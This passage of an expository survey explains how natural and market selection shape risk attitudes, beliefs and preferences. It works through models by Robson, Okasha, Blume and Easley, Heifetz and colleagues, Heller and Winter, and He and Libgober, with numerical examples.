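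A third type can outgrow both pure types under the shared coin if its members each gamble with probability *x* and otherwise take the sure 2.2. A fraction of the type then gambles each generation, much as the Kelly gambler bets a fraction of his money. The type grows fastest when *x* is about 0.31. It then averages 2.75 offspring in good generations and 1.83 in bad ones, so it multiplies by about 2.25 per generation, slightly more than the cautious type.

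Members of this type must be willing to take either option. An individual who maximised her expected offspring would be indifferent only if she gave the bad outcome a probability of 60%, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, so selection has in effect made her pessimistic about a fair coin. The same behaviour could also come from an accurate belief and a concern with relative success, because beliefs and utilities can offset each other. In a model by Curry, which Robson and Robalino describe, the winning type maximises its own offspring divided by the average of the rest of the population. On this measure, the gamble in the example has an expected value of ½ × 1/1.83 + ½ × 4/2.75 = 1, and so does the sure option.

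Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with any preference other than logarithmic utility will almost certainly disappear relative to one that has it. In the example above, this applies to the type as a whole when its members share their luck. When each member tosses her own coin, the type's growth depends on the average outcome, and caution only slows it.

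Shared risk may also have affected how patient people are. In a growing population, a child born early counts for more than one born late because it starts to reproduce sooner. But average growth over human evolution must have been close to zero, which seems to leave mortality as the only reason for impatience. Robson and Robalino calculate that shared catastrophes would raise the expected rate of impatience. From birth rates among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, they estimate that a population in which nobody died before the age of 45 would grow by 5.5% a year. In their calculation, ordinary deaths remove 2% a year, and once a century, on average, a catastrophe leaves only 3% of the population alive. The catastrophe adds about one percentage point to an individual's annual risk of death, but it lowers long-run growth by 0.01 × log(1/0.03), or 3.5 points.

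Growth is then close to zero, yet selection favours discounting the future at 5.5% a year, because a catastrophe that strikes all ages equally does not change the trade-off between having a child now and having one later. Robson and Robalino point to genetic evidence that the ancestral population of modern humans once fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000. But they chose the frequency and severity of the catastrophe to make net growth zero, so the calculation shows only that such a discount rate could have evolved.

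### Continuous time and an experiment

Robatto and Szentes (2013) found that Robson's distinction can disappear if births happen continuously instead of once per generation. In their model, the whole population reproduces at rate *r*₁ in one state of the environment and *r*₂ in another, and the two states are equally common in the long run. If the first state has occupied *T*₁ of a total time *T*, the population has grown by a factor of exp(*r*₁*T*₁ + *r*₂(*T* − *T*₁)). Its growth rate therefore approaches the plain average, (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2, and selection favors neither this shared gamble nor a steady rate equal to that average.

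The penalty for shared risk comes from the curvature of the logarithm, which matters when growth comes in large jumps. Over a very short interval, the population multiplies by a number close to 1, where the logarithm is almost a straight line, so the penalty disappears in a continuous-time model. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that this happens only because the model assumes the same birth and death rates for every individual, regardless of age. Real animals cannot reproduce at birth, and the delay before they can has much the same effect as a generation. If all reproduction happened at a single age, the continuous model would give essentially the same results as Robson's. With more general life histories, the distinction between shared and individual risk usually returns, although in some cases selection favours the shared risk.

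Theory alone cannot establish how large the effect is in humans, so Oprea and Robalino (2024) tested whether people treat the two kinds of risk differently. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and then a laser fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed sum per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. Subjects working alone stacked an average of 19.5, a normal degree of caution for such experiments.

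Each subject also did one of three social versions of the task. In the first, her choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and one laser determined everyone's outcome. Her own chances were the same as when she was alone, but subjects chose more cautiously. This could have been reluctance to take risks on behalf of others, so in the second version each subject chose only for herself, after seeing the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser. Subjects were again more cautious than when alone. In the third, the subject's own stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when the others lost. The extra caution disappeared, and subjects took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not significant.

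These results agree with Robson's prediction, which few people would have thought to test without the evolutionary argument, but the effect is small. The researchers summarised each subject's attitude to risk by an exponent *r*, where the utility of *x* is *xʳ*. The exponent averaged 0.738 when subjects were alone and fell by 0.0118 in the first social version. Under this utility function, that drop lowers the best stack by only about a fifth of a box. Robson and Robalino note that the drop is statistically significant and comparable to the measured difference between men and women. The theory also has to assume that people apply a rule of thumb that evolved for larger groups, because a risk shared with 30 strangers has no noticeable effect on the growth of a large population. A general wish to be ahead of others, whatever its origin, would produce the same pattern.

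### The evolution of Bayesian updating

If selection can shape the choice rule, it may also shape the updating rule. The philosopher Samir Okasha asks in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* whether animals that update by Bayes' rule would outcompete others. His example is an animal that forages where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator. The table gives the number of offspring it gains from each action.

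| Action | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Before acting, the animal receives a signal that reliably indicates whether a predator is present, but not which kind. An animal that ignores the signal does best by always staying, and averages 5 offspring. A very cautious animal might respond to a danger signal by choosing the action with the best worst case, which is fleeing, and would average 5.67. An animal that follows Bayes' rule concludes from a danger signal that the predator is a snake with probability 2/3. Climbing then yields 8/3 offspring on average and fleeing 4/3, so it climbs and averages 6.33 overall.

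No other policy does better, in this example or in general. A policy's expected score is the sum, over all signals, of the signal's probability times the expected score of the chosen action given that signal. The policy can choose a different action for each signal, so each term can be maximized independently. A policy is therefore optimal if and only if it always picks an action with the highest expected score given the signal, as an accurate Bayesian would.

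As Okasha acknowledges, an animal could follow this policy without having any probabilities to update, like the umbrella app with the two-line table. It needs Bayes' rule only if it has something like beliefs, they start out accurate, and it acts on them by maximising expected offspring. His argument is stronger than earlier ones from rational choice theory, which supported Bayes' rule only for an agent that maximises expected utility after updating. Since the policy is optimal among all possible policies, no other combination of updating rule and choice rule can beat updating by Bayes' rule and maximising expected offspring.

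The proof takes expected offspring as the score, which is correct for risks that individuals face separately, such as encounters with snakes, but not for shared risks, such as the weather. Okasha points out that under shared risk an updating rule other than Bayes' rule could have the advantage. Suppose everyone in the population that gambles on 1 or 4 offspring receives the same forecast, which raises the probability of a good season from 50% to 60%. The best proportion of gamblers then rises from 31% to 61%. But individuals must still be willing to take either option, so an individual who maximises expected offspring must act as if the probability of a good season were 40%, both before and after the forecast. A Bayesian who understood the forecast would change her probability. If each individual instead received a separate signal, the best policy would again match Bayes' rule, but starting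 from a pessimistic prior.

Measuring offspring relative to the population average, as Curry and the biologist Grafen proposed, can rescue Okasha's argument for Bayesian updating. Okasha doubts that animals could do this, because they would have to know how everyone else was faring in each possible state. He thinks they probably use their own number of offspring as a substitute, though evidence that animals treat shared and individual risks differently would refute this. Oprea and Robalino's experiment offers some such evidence for humans, but the small effect they found suggests that the substitute is usually close. Okasha concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve, but he calls the case "not watertight" and notes that humans are notoriously bad at such updating.

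### Markets with fixed saving rates

In the 1950s, several economists argued that markets select for rationality much as nature selects for fitness. Milton Friedman wrote that firms prosper when their behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising profit and lose resources when it is not, whatever the reasoning behind it. Others extended the argument to investors, whose mistakes should cost them money until only accurate forecasters influence prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this the *market selection hypothesis*. Armen Alchian had already seen one limit to it, which is that markets reward the best of the existing competitors even if all of them perform poorly. Dutta and Radner (1999) found another limit. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out any reserves above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm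 that keeps more has a chance of surviving forever, although it is worth less to its owners.

To study investors, Blume and Easley used securities that each pay 1 unit if a particular state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Markets are *complete* if traders can in effect buy such a claim on every possible state. Suppose a trader always saves a fraction δ of her wealth and puts a share αₛ of her savings into the security for state *s*, whose price is *q*ₛ. If state *s* occurs, her wealth multiplies by δαₛ/*q*ₛ. Everyone pays the same price, so prices cancel when two traders are compared. In the long run, the trader with the higher value of

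log δ − *D*(ρ, α), where *D*(ρ, α) = Σₛ ρₛ log(ρₛ/αₛ),

takes over all the wealth. *D* is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far the portfolio α is from the true probabilities ρ. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise.

If all traders save at the same rate, the one whose portfolio is closest to the true probabilities wins. A trader with logarithmic utility divides her savings in proportion to her beliefs, so if her beliefs are accurate, her portfolio is ideal. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that she ends up with all the wealth. But an accurate trader with a different attitude to risk may lose. Suppose a fair coin toss determines the state, and a logarithmic trader who believes heads has a 60% chance owns nearly all the wealth. The price of heads is then about 0.6, and the price of tails about 0.4. A small trader who knows that the coin is fair and doesn't mind risk puts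 all her savings on tails and loses them the first time the coin lands heads. Even if she were somewhat risk-averse, with utility *x* to the power 2/3, she would put 69% on tails. That is further from the true probabilities than her rival's 60% on heads, so her share of the wealth would shrink.

Blume and Easley also considered two papers from the early 1990s by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann on investors with mistaken beliefs. In the first, such investors can earn higher expected returns than investors with accurate beliefs because they take more risk. As with the gambler who bets half her wealth, a higher expected return does not determine whether they survive. In the second, overconfident investors can come to dominate the market, but the model assumes that their trades do not affect prices. If they did, others could profit from their mistakes.

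### Markets in which traders choose how much to save

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose their saving as well as their portfolios. He found that when traders are equally patient and some have accurate expectations, only those whose forecasts become accurate survive. Blume and Easley (2006) generalised the result in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* They showed that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives if the total amount to consume is bounded and no trader can gain without another losing (which holds in equilibrium when markets are complete).

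Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive a simple measure of survival for states that are independent from one period to the next. Trader *i* has a discount factor βᵢ, which is the weight she gives to next period's utility relative to this period's. She believes that the states have probabilities ρⁱ, and consuming *c* gives her utility *u*ᵢ(*c*). In equilibrium, her marginal utility in any history, multiplied by the weight and the probability she gives that history, must be proportional to the price of consumption there. That price is the same for everyone. For two traders after *t* periods, in which state *s* has occurred *n*ₛ times, this implies

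*u*₂′(*c*₂) / *u*₁′(*c*₁) = κ (β₁/β₂)ᵗ Πₛ (ρ¹ₛ/ρ²ₛ)^*n*ₛ,

where κ is a constant that depends on their initial wealth. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* removes the effect of κ in the long run, and *n*ₛ/*t* approaches the true probability ρₛ. The right-hand side then approaches the difference between the two traders' values of the *survival index*

log βᵢ − *D*(ρ, ρⁱ).

If the first trader's index is higher, the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so the first trader's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The second trader's must therefore become infinite, which happens only if her consumption approaches zero. Risk attitudes do not appear in the index because the argument uses only two properties of utility: more consumption is always better, and marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero.

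The index has the same form as the measure for fixed saving rates, with patience in place of the saving rate and beliefs in place of the portfolio. For a logarithmic trader the two are identical, since she saves a fraction β of her wealth and invests in proportion to her beliefs. Other traders adjust their saving to their circumstances, so an accurate trader whose share of wealth would have shrunk under a fixed saving rate can survive.

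Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. For a fair coin, a trader who believes in a 60% chance of heads and has a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of −0.0202 − 0.0204, or about −0.041. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. The accurate trader vanishes, and the price of heads settles near 0.6 even though she had the correct belief from the start. The patient trader would still win with any belief up to about 62%. Risk attitudes can affect how fast a trader disappears, but not whether she does. If both traders have logarithmic utility, the accurate trader's consumption relative to her rival's falls tenfold about every 215 periods, and if both are four times as averse to risk, the same fall takes about 860 periods.

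When traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, market selection has exactly the same form as Bayes' rule. The price of each security is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose two equally rich traders bet on a coin, and the first believes the chance of heads is 50% while the second believes it is 60%. The price of heads is then 0.55. If the coin lands heads, the second trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 54.5%. A Bayesian who initially considered the two beliefs equally likely to be correct would now also give the second trader's belief a probability of 54.5%. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, the second trader's share is down to 11.5% and the price is 0.51.

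This kind of learning can only select among beliefs that some trader already holds. If no trader is accurate, prices converge to the beliefs of the trader closest to the truth. If two traders bet on a fair coin and one believes the chance of heads is 40% and the other 60%, they are equally far from the truth, and wealth passes back and forth between them forever. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, prove that a trader with less than the highest index vanishes, but report that a trader tied for the highest index may vanish too.

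Traders can also learn individually, and the market then selects among their priors. Suppose a Bayesian starts by thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, while an equally rich and patient rival knows the coin is fair. The Bayesian eventually learns the truth, so her average error per toss approaches zero. But with logarithmic utility and equal numbers of heads and tails, her wealth is about 12% of her rival's after 100 tosses and about 1.3% after 10,000. She never recovers what she lost while learning, and her small continuing errors add to the loss. Blume and Easley show more generally that among Bayesians whose priors allow for the truth, the market favours those with fewer unknown quantities to learn.

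They also prove that any rule for forecasting the next state from past states is equivalent to Bayesian updating from some prior. A trader who seems to ignore the evidence may have started with a prior under which the evidence was irrelevant. A record of forecasts alone therefore cannot show that a trader is not a Bayesian. Competition eliminates bad forecasts, but an observer can attribute a bad forecast to the prior or to the updating rule, depending on how they describe the trader.

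### When risk attitudes matter again

The argument for the survival index fails if total consumption grows quickly enough. Suppose it grows at a steady rate *g* and traders have constant relative risk aversion γ (a logarithmic trader has γ = 1, and higher values mean more caution). The same steps then give an index of log β − *D*(ρ, ρⁱ) − γ*g*. With growth of 2% per period and equal patience, an accurate trader with γ = 4 loses 0.08 through the last term. A logarithmic trader who is wrong about the coin by ten percentage points loses 0.02 through the last term and another 0.02 through her error, so she survives and the accurate trader vanishes. The more cautious trader wants to consume some of her future riches now, so she saves too little to keep up with the economy.

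The number of traders also matters. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) replaces the finite group of traders with a continuum. Attitudes to risk then affect survival, and the market can favour "lucky" traders with incorrect beliefs over "skilled" ones with accurate beliefs. Prices still become efficient, so an observer could not infer from correct prices that the surviving traders had accurate beliefs.

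Incomplete markets are a more serious problem, because real traders cannot buy a claim on every possible event. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, an earlier draft of their article, Blume and Easley (2002) explain that a trader with mistaken beliefs may then save enough to make up for her bad investments. In an extreme case with only one asset, nobody can bet on how well it will do, so every trader earns the same return and the one who saves the largest fraction of her wealth wins.

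Suppose the asset returns 5% per period and two traders both have β = 0.95 and γ = 2. The trader who correctly expects 5% saves 95.1% of her wealth each period. The other wrongly expects no return and saves 97.5% to protect her future consumption, so her wealth grows by about 2.5% per period relative to the accurate trader's. As the pessimist takes over, competition for the asset pushes its return down to about 2.6%, but an accurate trader who foresees this still saves only 96.2%. If markets were complete, she could profit from the pessimist's error by selling her insurance against low returns. With only one asset, she cannot make this trade, and her correct forecast leads her to save less than the pessimist.

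The effect reverses for traders who are less cautious than a logarithmic trader. With γ = 0.5, a trader who correctly expects 5% saves 94.8%, while an optimist who expects 10% saves 99.3%. Incomplete markets therefore do not consistently favour optimism or pessimism. A logarithmic trader saves 95% whatever she expects, so errors in her forecasts do not distort her saving. This fits Sandroni's observation, reported by Blume and Easley, that accurate traders with logarithmic utility have an advantage even when markets are incomplete.

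## Agents selected by playing games against each other

In the earlier cases, selection gave the agent a goal other than the selection objective to make up for something the agent lacked, such as ancestral information or the ability to plan ahead. An agent with accurate beliefs and unlimited reasoning could have done no better than pursue the objective itself. But when agents earn their scores by playing games against each other, even such an agent may score higher if it wants something other than a high score, because other players who can see what kind of agent they face adjust their play to it.

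The idea goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. Economists later built it into models of selection, an approach called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In these models, selection acts on the preferences or beliefs that agents bring to a game. The agents make the moves that seem best to them, and their actual payoffs determine which preferences or beliefs spread.

### Two firms choosing quantities

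Two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and production costs nothing. Each firm's owner picks a manager, who then sets that firm's quantity. The owners are the selectors, and their objective is profit.

A manager who maximises profit and expects the other firm to produce *x*₂ chooses *x*₁ = (1 − *x*₂)/2. If both managers do this, each firm produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither manager could do better by changing only their own quantity.

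Suppose the first owner instead hires a manager who likes size for its own sake, and who values each unit sold at *t* more than its price. This manager maximises *x*₁(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) + *tx*₁. If the other manager can see this and still maximises profit, the quantities become

*x*₁ = (1 + 2*t*)/3 and *x*₂ = (1 − *t*)/3,

and the first firm earns (1 + 2*t*)(1 − *t*)/9. The best *t* is 1/4. The first firm then produces 1/2, the second cuts back to 1/4, and the first earns 1/8, which is more than 1/9. Economists call this the *Stackelberg* outcome. The first firm would reach the same result if it could choose its quantity first and commit to it.

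The second owner can do the same. If one manager has a bonus of *s* per unit, the other firm's owner does best by offering (1 − *s*)/4. When both bonuses are 1/5, and only then, neither owner can gain by changing. Each firm then produces 2/5, the price falls to 1/5 and each earns 2/25. The table gives the profits of the first and second firm.

| | Second manager has no bonus | Second manager has a bonus of 1/5 |
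|---|---|---|
| **First manager has no bonus** | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.071 and 0.124 |
| **First manager has a bonus of 1/5** | 0.124 and 0.071 | 0.080 and 0.080 |

Each owner earns more by using the bonus, whatever the other does, but when both use it, both earn less than if neither had. Selection for profit has produced managers who do not maximise profit.

A false belief can have the same effect as the bonus. A manager who cares only about profit, but thinks that demand starts at 6/5 instead of 1, maximises *x*₁(6/5 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), which is the same expression as before with *t* = 1/5. So does a manager who always expects the other firm to produce 1/5 less than it does. Both choose the same quantity as the manager with the bonus against any rival. The three would react differently to evidence, because the two mistaken managers expect a price of 2/5 and find that it is 1/5. Seeing the actual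 price would not change a manager's taste for size, but the false beliefs last only if the manager does not learn from prices.

### Why slight distortions usually pay

The example illustrates a general pattern. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, separate two effects of a distorted preference. The direct effect comes from the change in the player's own behaviour, and the indirect effect comes from the other player's response. In the duopoly, the first manager's overproduction would reduce his firm's profit by 4*t*²/9 if the other firm kept producing 1/3. The other firm's cutback adds *t*(1 + 2*t*)/9. With a bonus of *t* = 0.01, the gain is about 25 times the loss.

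Slightly distorting a player's objective has little direct effect on their payoff, because they start from the best reply, where small changes in their own behaviour barely alter the payoff. But the other player is not trying to maximise the first player's payoff, so a small change in the other's behaviour usually affects that payoff in proportion to the size of the change. Heifetz and colleagues prove that for almost every game with continuous choices, and almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion raises the player's payoff. If more successful types grow at the expense of less successful ones, the population therefore does not converge on payoff maximisers.

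The theorem does not predict which distortion will evolve. Among distortions that range from altruism to spite, a little spite hurts in any game where a little altruism helps, but the reverse may be true in another game. The theorem also requires an equilibrium from which players can move slightly in either direction. If the best move is already the lowest or highest possible, a slight distortion may change nothing.

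The distortion must also be able to influence another agent's behaviour. The traders in Blume and Easley's markets take prices as given, so none can gain by changing how the others behave.

### Seen, partly seen and hidden types

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies games with a finite number of moves and puts no limit on which preferences can arise. It considers players who always see each other's preferences, never see them, or see them with some probability. If players always see them, only efficient outcomes can be stable. An outcome is efficient if no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a population of defectors, mutants who cooperate only with each other do as well as anyone against the defectors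 and better among themselves, so defection is not stable.

By this standard the duopoly outcome is not stable, because two firms that each produced 1/4 would earn 1/8 instead of 2/25. Mutants who recognised each other and restricted output together could therefore spread through a single population whose members play one another. The owners in the example cannot produce such managers, because they can choose only the size of a per-unit bonus, and a manager with a fixed bonus overproduces against everyone. When types are visible, the result of selection therefore depends heavily on which designs are allowed, since selection leads to efficiency if every preference is available but away from it if only a per-unit bonus is.

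If types are completely hidden, a distortion gives no advantage. The other player cannot respond to a taste they cannot see, so only the direct effect remains, which lowers the distorted player's own payoff. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models, including that of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in which payoff maximisation is evolutionarily stable when types are hidden.

In the duopoly, the bias shrinks as managers see each other's bonuses less often, but it disappears only if they never do. Suppose that with probability *p* both managers see each other's bonus, and otherwise neither does and each expects the other to be the usual manager. The bonus that neither owner wants to change is then 2*p*/(9 + *p*) (calculated here for illustration). It is 0.2 when managers always see each other's bonus, about 0.105 when they see it half the time, and about 0.022 when they see it one time in ten.

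Noise has a different effect. In an example by Heifetz and colleagues, each player sees the other's bias plus a random error of limited size. Player *i* earns (α − *bx*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, where *b* lies between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly the players affect each other. If the initial biases lie within some large enough range, the population settles on a bias of

*b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²).

Perfect observation would give the same value. Setting α and *b* to 1, at the edge of the permitted range, gives the duopoly's 1/5. The bias is zero only when *b* is zero and the players do not affect each other. Otherwise it is positive, whether a player's output harms or helps the other. Heifetz and colleagues interpret the bias as overconfidence, since the players overestimate the return to their own actions. They could not extend their general theorem to noisy observation. Games with noisy observation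 usually have a continuum of equilibria, and the effect of a distortion depends on which equilibrium the players are in.

### Mimicry

One objection is that players can fake the signs of a type. Suppose both managers have a bonus of 1/5, and one owner replaces hers with an impostor who displays the same liking for size but cares only about profit. The other firm still produces 2/5. The impostor's best reply is to produce 3/10, which earns a profit of 0.09 instead of 0.08. Impostors should therefore spread. As they do, the signs stop predicting behaviour, so types are effectively hidden and both firms return to producing 1/3. Mimicry raises both firms' profits in this example, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would destroy the cooperation that recognition made possible.

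One reply is that faking carries a penalty. The impostor gains only 0.01 per game, so even a small penalty might make the disguise not worthwhile. Heifetz and colleagues report a version of their model in which players can display a false type, but lose payoff in proportion to the square of the difference between the false type and the true one. The population still settles on a nonzero bias.

Another reply is that some biases are hard to separate from the signs that reveal them. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) mentions reading only a partisan newspaper, following a religion with passion and having a narcissistic personality. Each of these both maintains a belief and displays it. This makes deception harder but not impossible, since a person can subscribe to a newspaper without believing it. The models are therefore most convincing for people who know each other well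 and for managers with public contracts, and least convincing for strangers. Even with a public contract, the owner might secretly promise the manager something else.

### Biased beliefs about the other player

Heller and Winter let selection act on beliefs instead of preferences. Each player has a function that turns the other's real strategy into a perceived one, and plays the best reply to what they perceive. In a *biased-belief equilibrium*, neither player would gain by having a different function.

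In the duopoly, accurate perception is not stable. A manager convinced that the other firm will produce nothing chooses an output of 1/2. A rival that perceives this accurately cuts its output to 1/4, and the deluded manager's firm earns 1/8.

The ordinary outcome of 1/3 each can still be stable if each manager is sure the other will produce 1/3 and ignores any sign to the contrary. Against such a rival, the deluded manager's firm earns only 1/12. The rival's firm earns 1/18, slightly less than the 1/16 it could earn by cutting its output, but its refusal to adjust makes the delusion unprofitable. Heller and Winter prove that such beliefs, which are accurate in equilibrium but do not change when a player departs from it, can support every Nash equilibrium of every game they consider.

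They also find a pattern in the direction of the bias when players at least perceive correctly whether the other's strategy has gone up or down. Players engage in wishful thinking, perceiving the other's strategy as more favourable to them than it is, in games where each responds to more effort by the other with more effort of their own. They do the same in games where each responds with less. The duopoly belongs to this second class if effort means holding back output, so wishful thinking there means underestimating the other firm's production. Pessimism occurs in a less common class of games, in which one player wants to match the other's changes and the other wants to offset them.

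Some laboratory evidence fits this account. Heller and Winter cite an experiment by Palfrey and Wang (2009), in which players' forecasts of their opponents' moves were systematically biased and less accurate than those of outside observers. But having a stake in an outcome may bias people's judgment for reasons unrelated to strategy, so the finding does not show that the bias exists because of its effect on opponents.

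False beliefs about an opponent's move are less powerful than tastes. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best move whatever the other player does, so no belief about the other's move can make a player cooperate. Heller and Winter find that mutual defection is the only possible outcome. A taste for cooperation, or a mistake about the payoffs, can change that outcome. A bonus and a belief were interchangeable for the two firms only because the best quantity for each firm depends on what the other produces.

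### Wrong models that fit the evidence

An agent with a fixed false belief has to keep it despite evidence against it. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies mistakes that can survive learning. Each agent has a model with unknown quantities, which it estimates from its own experience using Bayes' rule. The model is *misspecified* if no values of those quantities make it match the truth. With enough data, the agent's belief settles on the values that fit the data best.

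In their version of the duopoly, a manager is certain that each unit sold lowers the price by *r*, although the true figure is 1, and uses observed prices to estimate the starting point of demand, which is the price when nothing is sold. Against a rival with a correct model, this manager ends up producing 1/(2*r* + 1). If *r* is 1/2, the manager produces 1/2 and the rival 1/4, as in the Stackelberg outcome, and the average price is 1/4. The manager concludes that the starting point is 5/8, because 5/8 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/4. If that estimate were true, producing 1/2 would be the best choice. The estimate also predicts the average price exactly, so this manager never finds a reason to doubt the model, whereas every price surprised the manager who believed the starting point was 6/5.

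The outcome changes if both owners can choose what their managers believe about the slope. If both managers learn from the prices they see while competing with each other, each ends up producing a quantity equal to the price divided by the slope they believe in. An owner's best reply to a rival with slope *s* is a slope *r* with 1/*r* = 1 + 1/*s*. Starting from the correct slope of 1, the owners move to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end, and the price and both profits fall towards zero. (He and Libgober consider only one misspecified firm, and the extension to two is an illustration.) With bonuses, the same competition stopped at 1/5. A bonus and a wrong slope can produce identical behaviour against one rival but lead to different results when selection acts on both sides.

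An agent benefits from such a model only if the model excludes the truth. Suppose a new manager considers many slopes possible, including the correct one. In at least one equilibrium, this manager learns the correct slope from the data, behaves like everyone else and earns no more than they do. As He and Libgober point out, the same holds for any model that adds possibilities to a correct one, as long as players know each other's strategies.

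Learning can also make a mistaken agent more successful. In one of the paper's examples, players face either of two games with equal probability and can tell from their results which one it is. Players with a correct model earn 0.3 in the first game and 0.4 in the second, or 0.35 on average. A player who could commit to a move would earn 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.4 on average. An agent with a single fixed belief cannot reliably achieve this, because the best move to commit to in one game is a poor move in the other. No such agent can be sure of averaging more than 0.325.

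But suppose an agent chooses between two beliefs, one suited to each game, and both wrongly imply that its results depend only on its own move. Its results lead it to the belief suited to each game, and it then commits to the best move without knowing it. It averages 0.4. He and Libgober compare this mistake to the "illusion of control". Such a mistake can't help when other people's actions don't affect the payoff, because no model can then do better than a correct one.

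Because these agents learn, their success can depend on how common they are. In another example, two partners each invest 1 or 2 units. The numbers here are chosen for simplicity. Each unit returns, on average, the total that both partners invest. A player's first unit is free, and the second costs 5.5. If both invest 1, each earns 2, and if both invest 2, each earns 2.5. If they differ, the larger investor earns 0.5 and the smaller earns 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so accurate players always invest 1. Mistaken players believe that each unit returns 6 less than *b* times the total, and they estimate *b* from experience.

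When mistaken players are rare, nearly all their partners are accurate players who invest 1. The mistaken players invest 2, see a return of 3 on a total investment of 3, and infer that *b* is 3. This makes the second unit seem worthwhile, so they keep investing it and earn 0.5, while the accurate players earn 2. When mistaken players are common, they mostly meet each other, see a return of 4 on a total investment of 4, and infer that *b* is 2.5. At this lower estimate, they still invest 2 with each other but only 1 with accurate players. They then earn 2.5, while the accurate players earn 2.

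A small group of mistaken players would die out, but a population of them could resist accurate newcomers. He and Libgober prove that this reversal cannot occur between two types with fixed beliefs. When players form their beliefs from data, the result of selection on models can depend on which model was common at the start.

Like distorted tastes, mistaken models help only if players can tell which group they are facing. If nobody can, all players face the same mixture of opponents. In a single game where players know that mixture, those with a correct model play the best reply to it, so players with a mistaken model cannot earn more.

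### Contests between whole choice mechanisms

Selection might also act on complete mechanisms, each with its own utility function, beliefs and choice rule. Galeazzi and Franke take this approach in *Smart Transformations* (2015) and later work, where choice mechanisms compete across many different games.

A simple contest, calculated here for illustration, shows why the parts need to fit together. Two players face a long series of symmetric games with two moves each. The four possible payoffs in each game are random numbers between 0 and 1. Both players see the payoffs, but neither has any idea what the other will do. One type uses the *maximin* rule, which picks the move whose worst payoff is highest. Another type minimises its greatest possible regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of what its better move would have brought.

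| Mechanism | Average payoff against either of the first two types |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.600 |
| Smallest greatest regret | 0.617 |
| Correct prediction of the opponent's move | 0.667 |
| Random choice | 0.500 |

The regret type would displace the maximin type, whichever was more common at first. Both types follow the same rule of making the worst case as good as possible. They differ only in their utility, which is the payoff for the maximin type and minus the regret for the regret type. An agent that follows this rule does better if its utility is not the quantity selection scores it on.

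The advantage depends on the agent not assigning probabilities to the opponent's moves. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices with either utility function, because for each move by the opponent, converting payoffs to regrets subtracts the same amount from the payoffs of both the agent's moves.

In these games, the regret type also makes the same choices as an agent that gives the opponent's two moves equal probability and maximises its expected payoff. Suppose one move pays *a* or *b*, depending on the opponent's move, and the other pays *c* or *d*, with *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*. The greatest regret is *d* − *b* for the first move and *a* − *c* for the second. The first is smaller exactly when *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, which is when the first move has the higher average payoff. Selection on these games therefore cannot distinguish an agent with a flat prior from one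 with no prior.

More varied games would distinguish an agent that assigns equal probabilities to its opponent's moves from one that minimizes its maximum regret. If one of two available moves is better by 1 against two of the opponent's moves and worse by 1.5 against the third, the first agent chooses it and the second does not.

### Learning what other players want

An agent that could predict its opponent got the highest score in the contest. One way to predict people is to know what they want, an ability that psychologists treat as part of *theory of mind*. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) find that selection clearly favours individuals who can learn others' preferences if new situations keep arising, because they can apply what they learned about an opponent in old games to new ones. The advantage remains even if the ability has a small drawback.

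*The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014), an earlier version of the work, describes the competing type as naive players who adapt to each game separately through repeated exposure. The set of possible games keeps growing.

This favours the sophisticated type because the number of possible games grows faster than the number of preferences to learn. Suppose the first player can either end the game with a known outcome or let the second player choose between two others. The first player needs to know only which of those two the second prefers. With ten possible outcomes, there are 360 such games but only 45 pairs of outcomes to compare, so each preference learned is useful in eight games. An eleventh outcome adds 135 games but only ten pairs. The naive player has to learn each new game by playing it, and so falls further behind as the number of outcomes grows.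 The argument resembles Robson's about storing utilities for meals, but here the player learns another player's utilities.

If no new games were introduced, the sophisticated player would eventually lose its advantage, because the naive player would learn the right move in every game. The sophisticated player would still have to spend resources on its extra ability.

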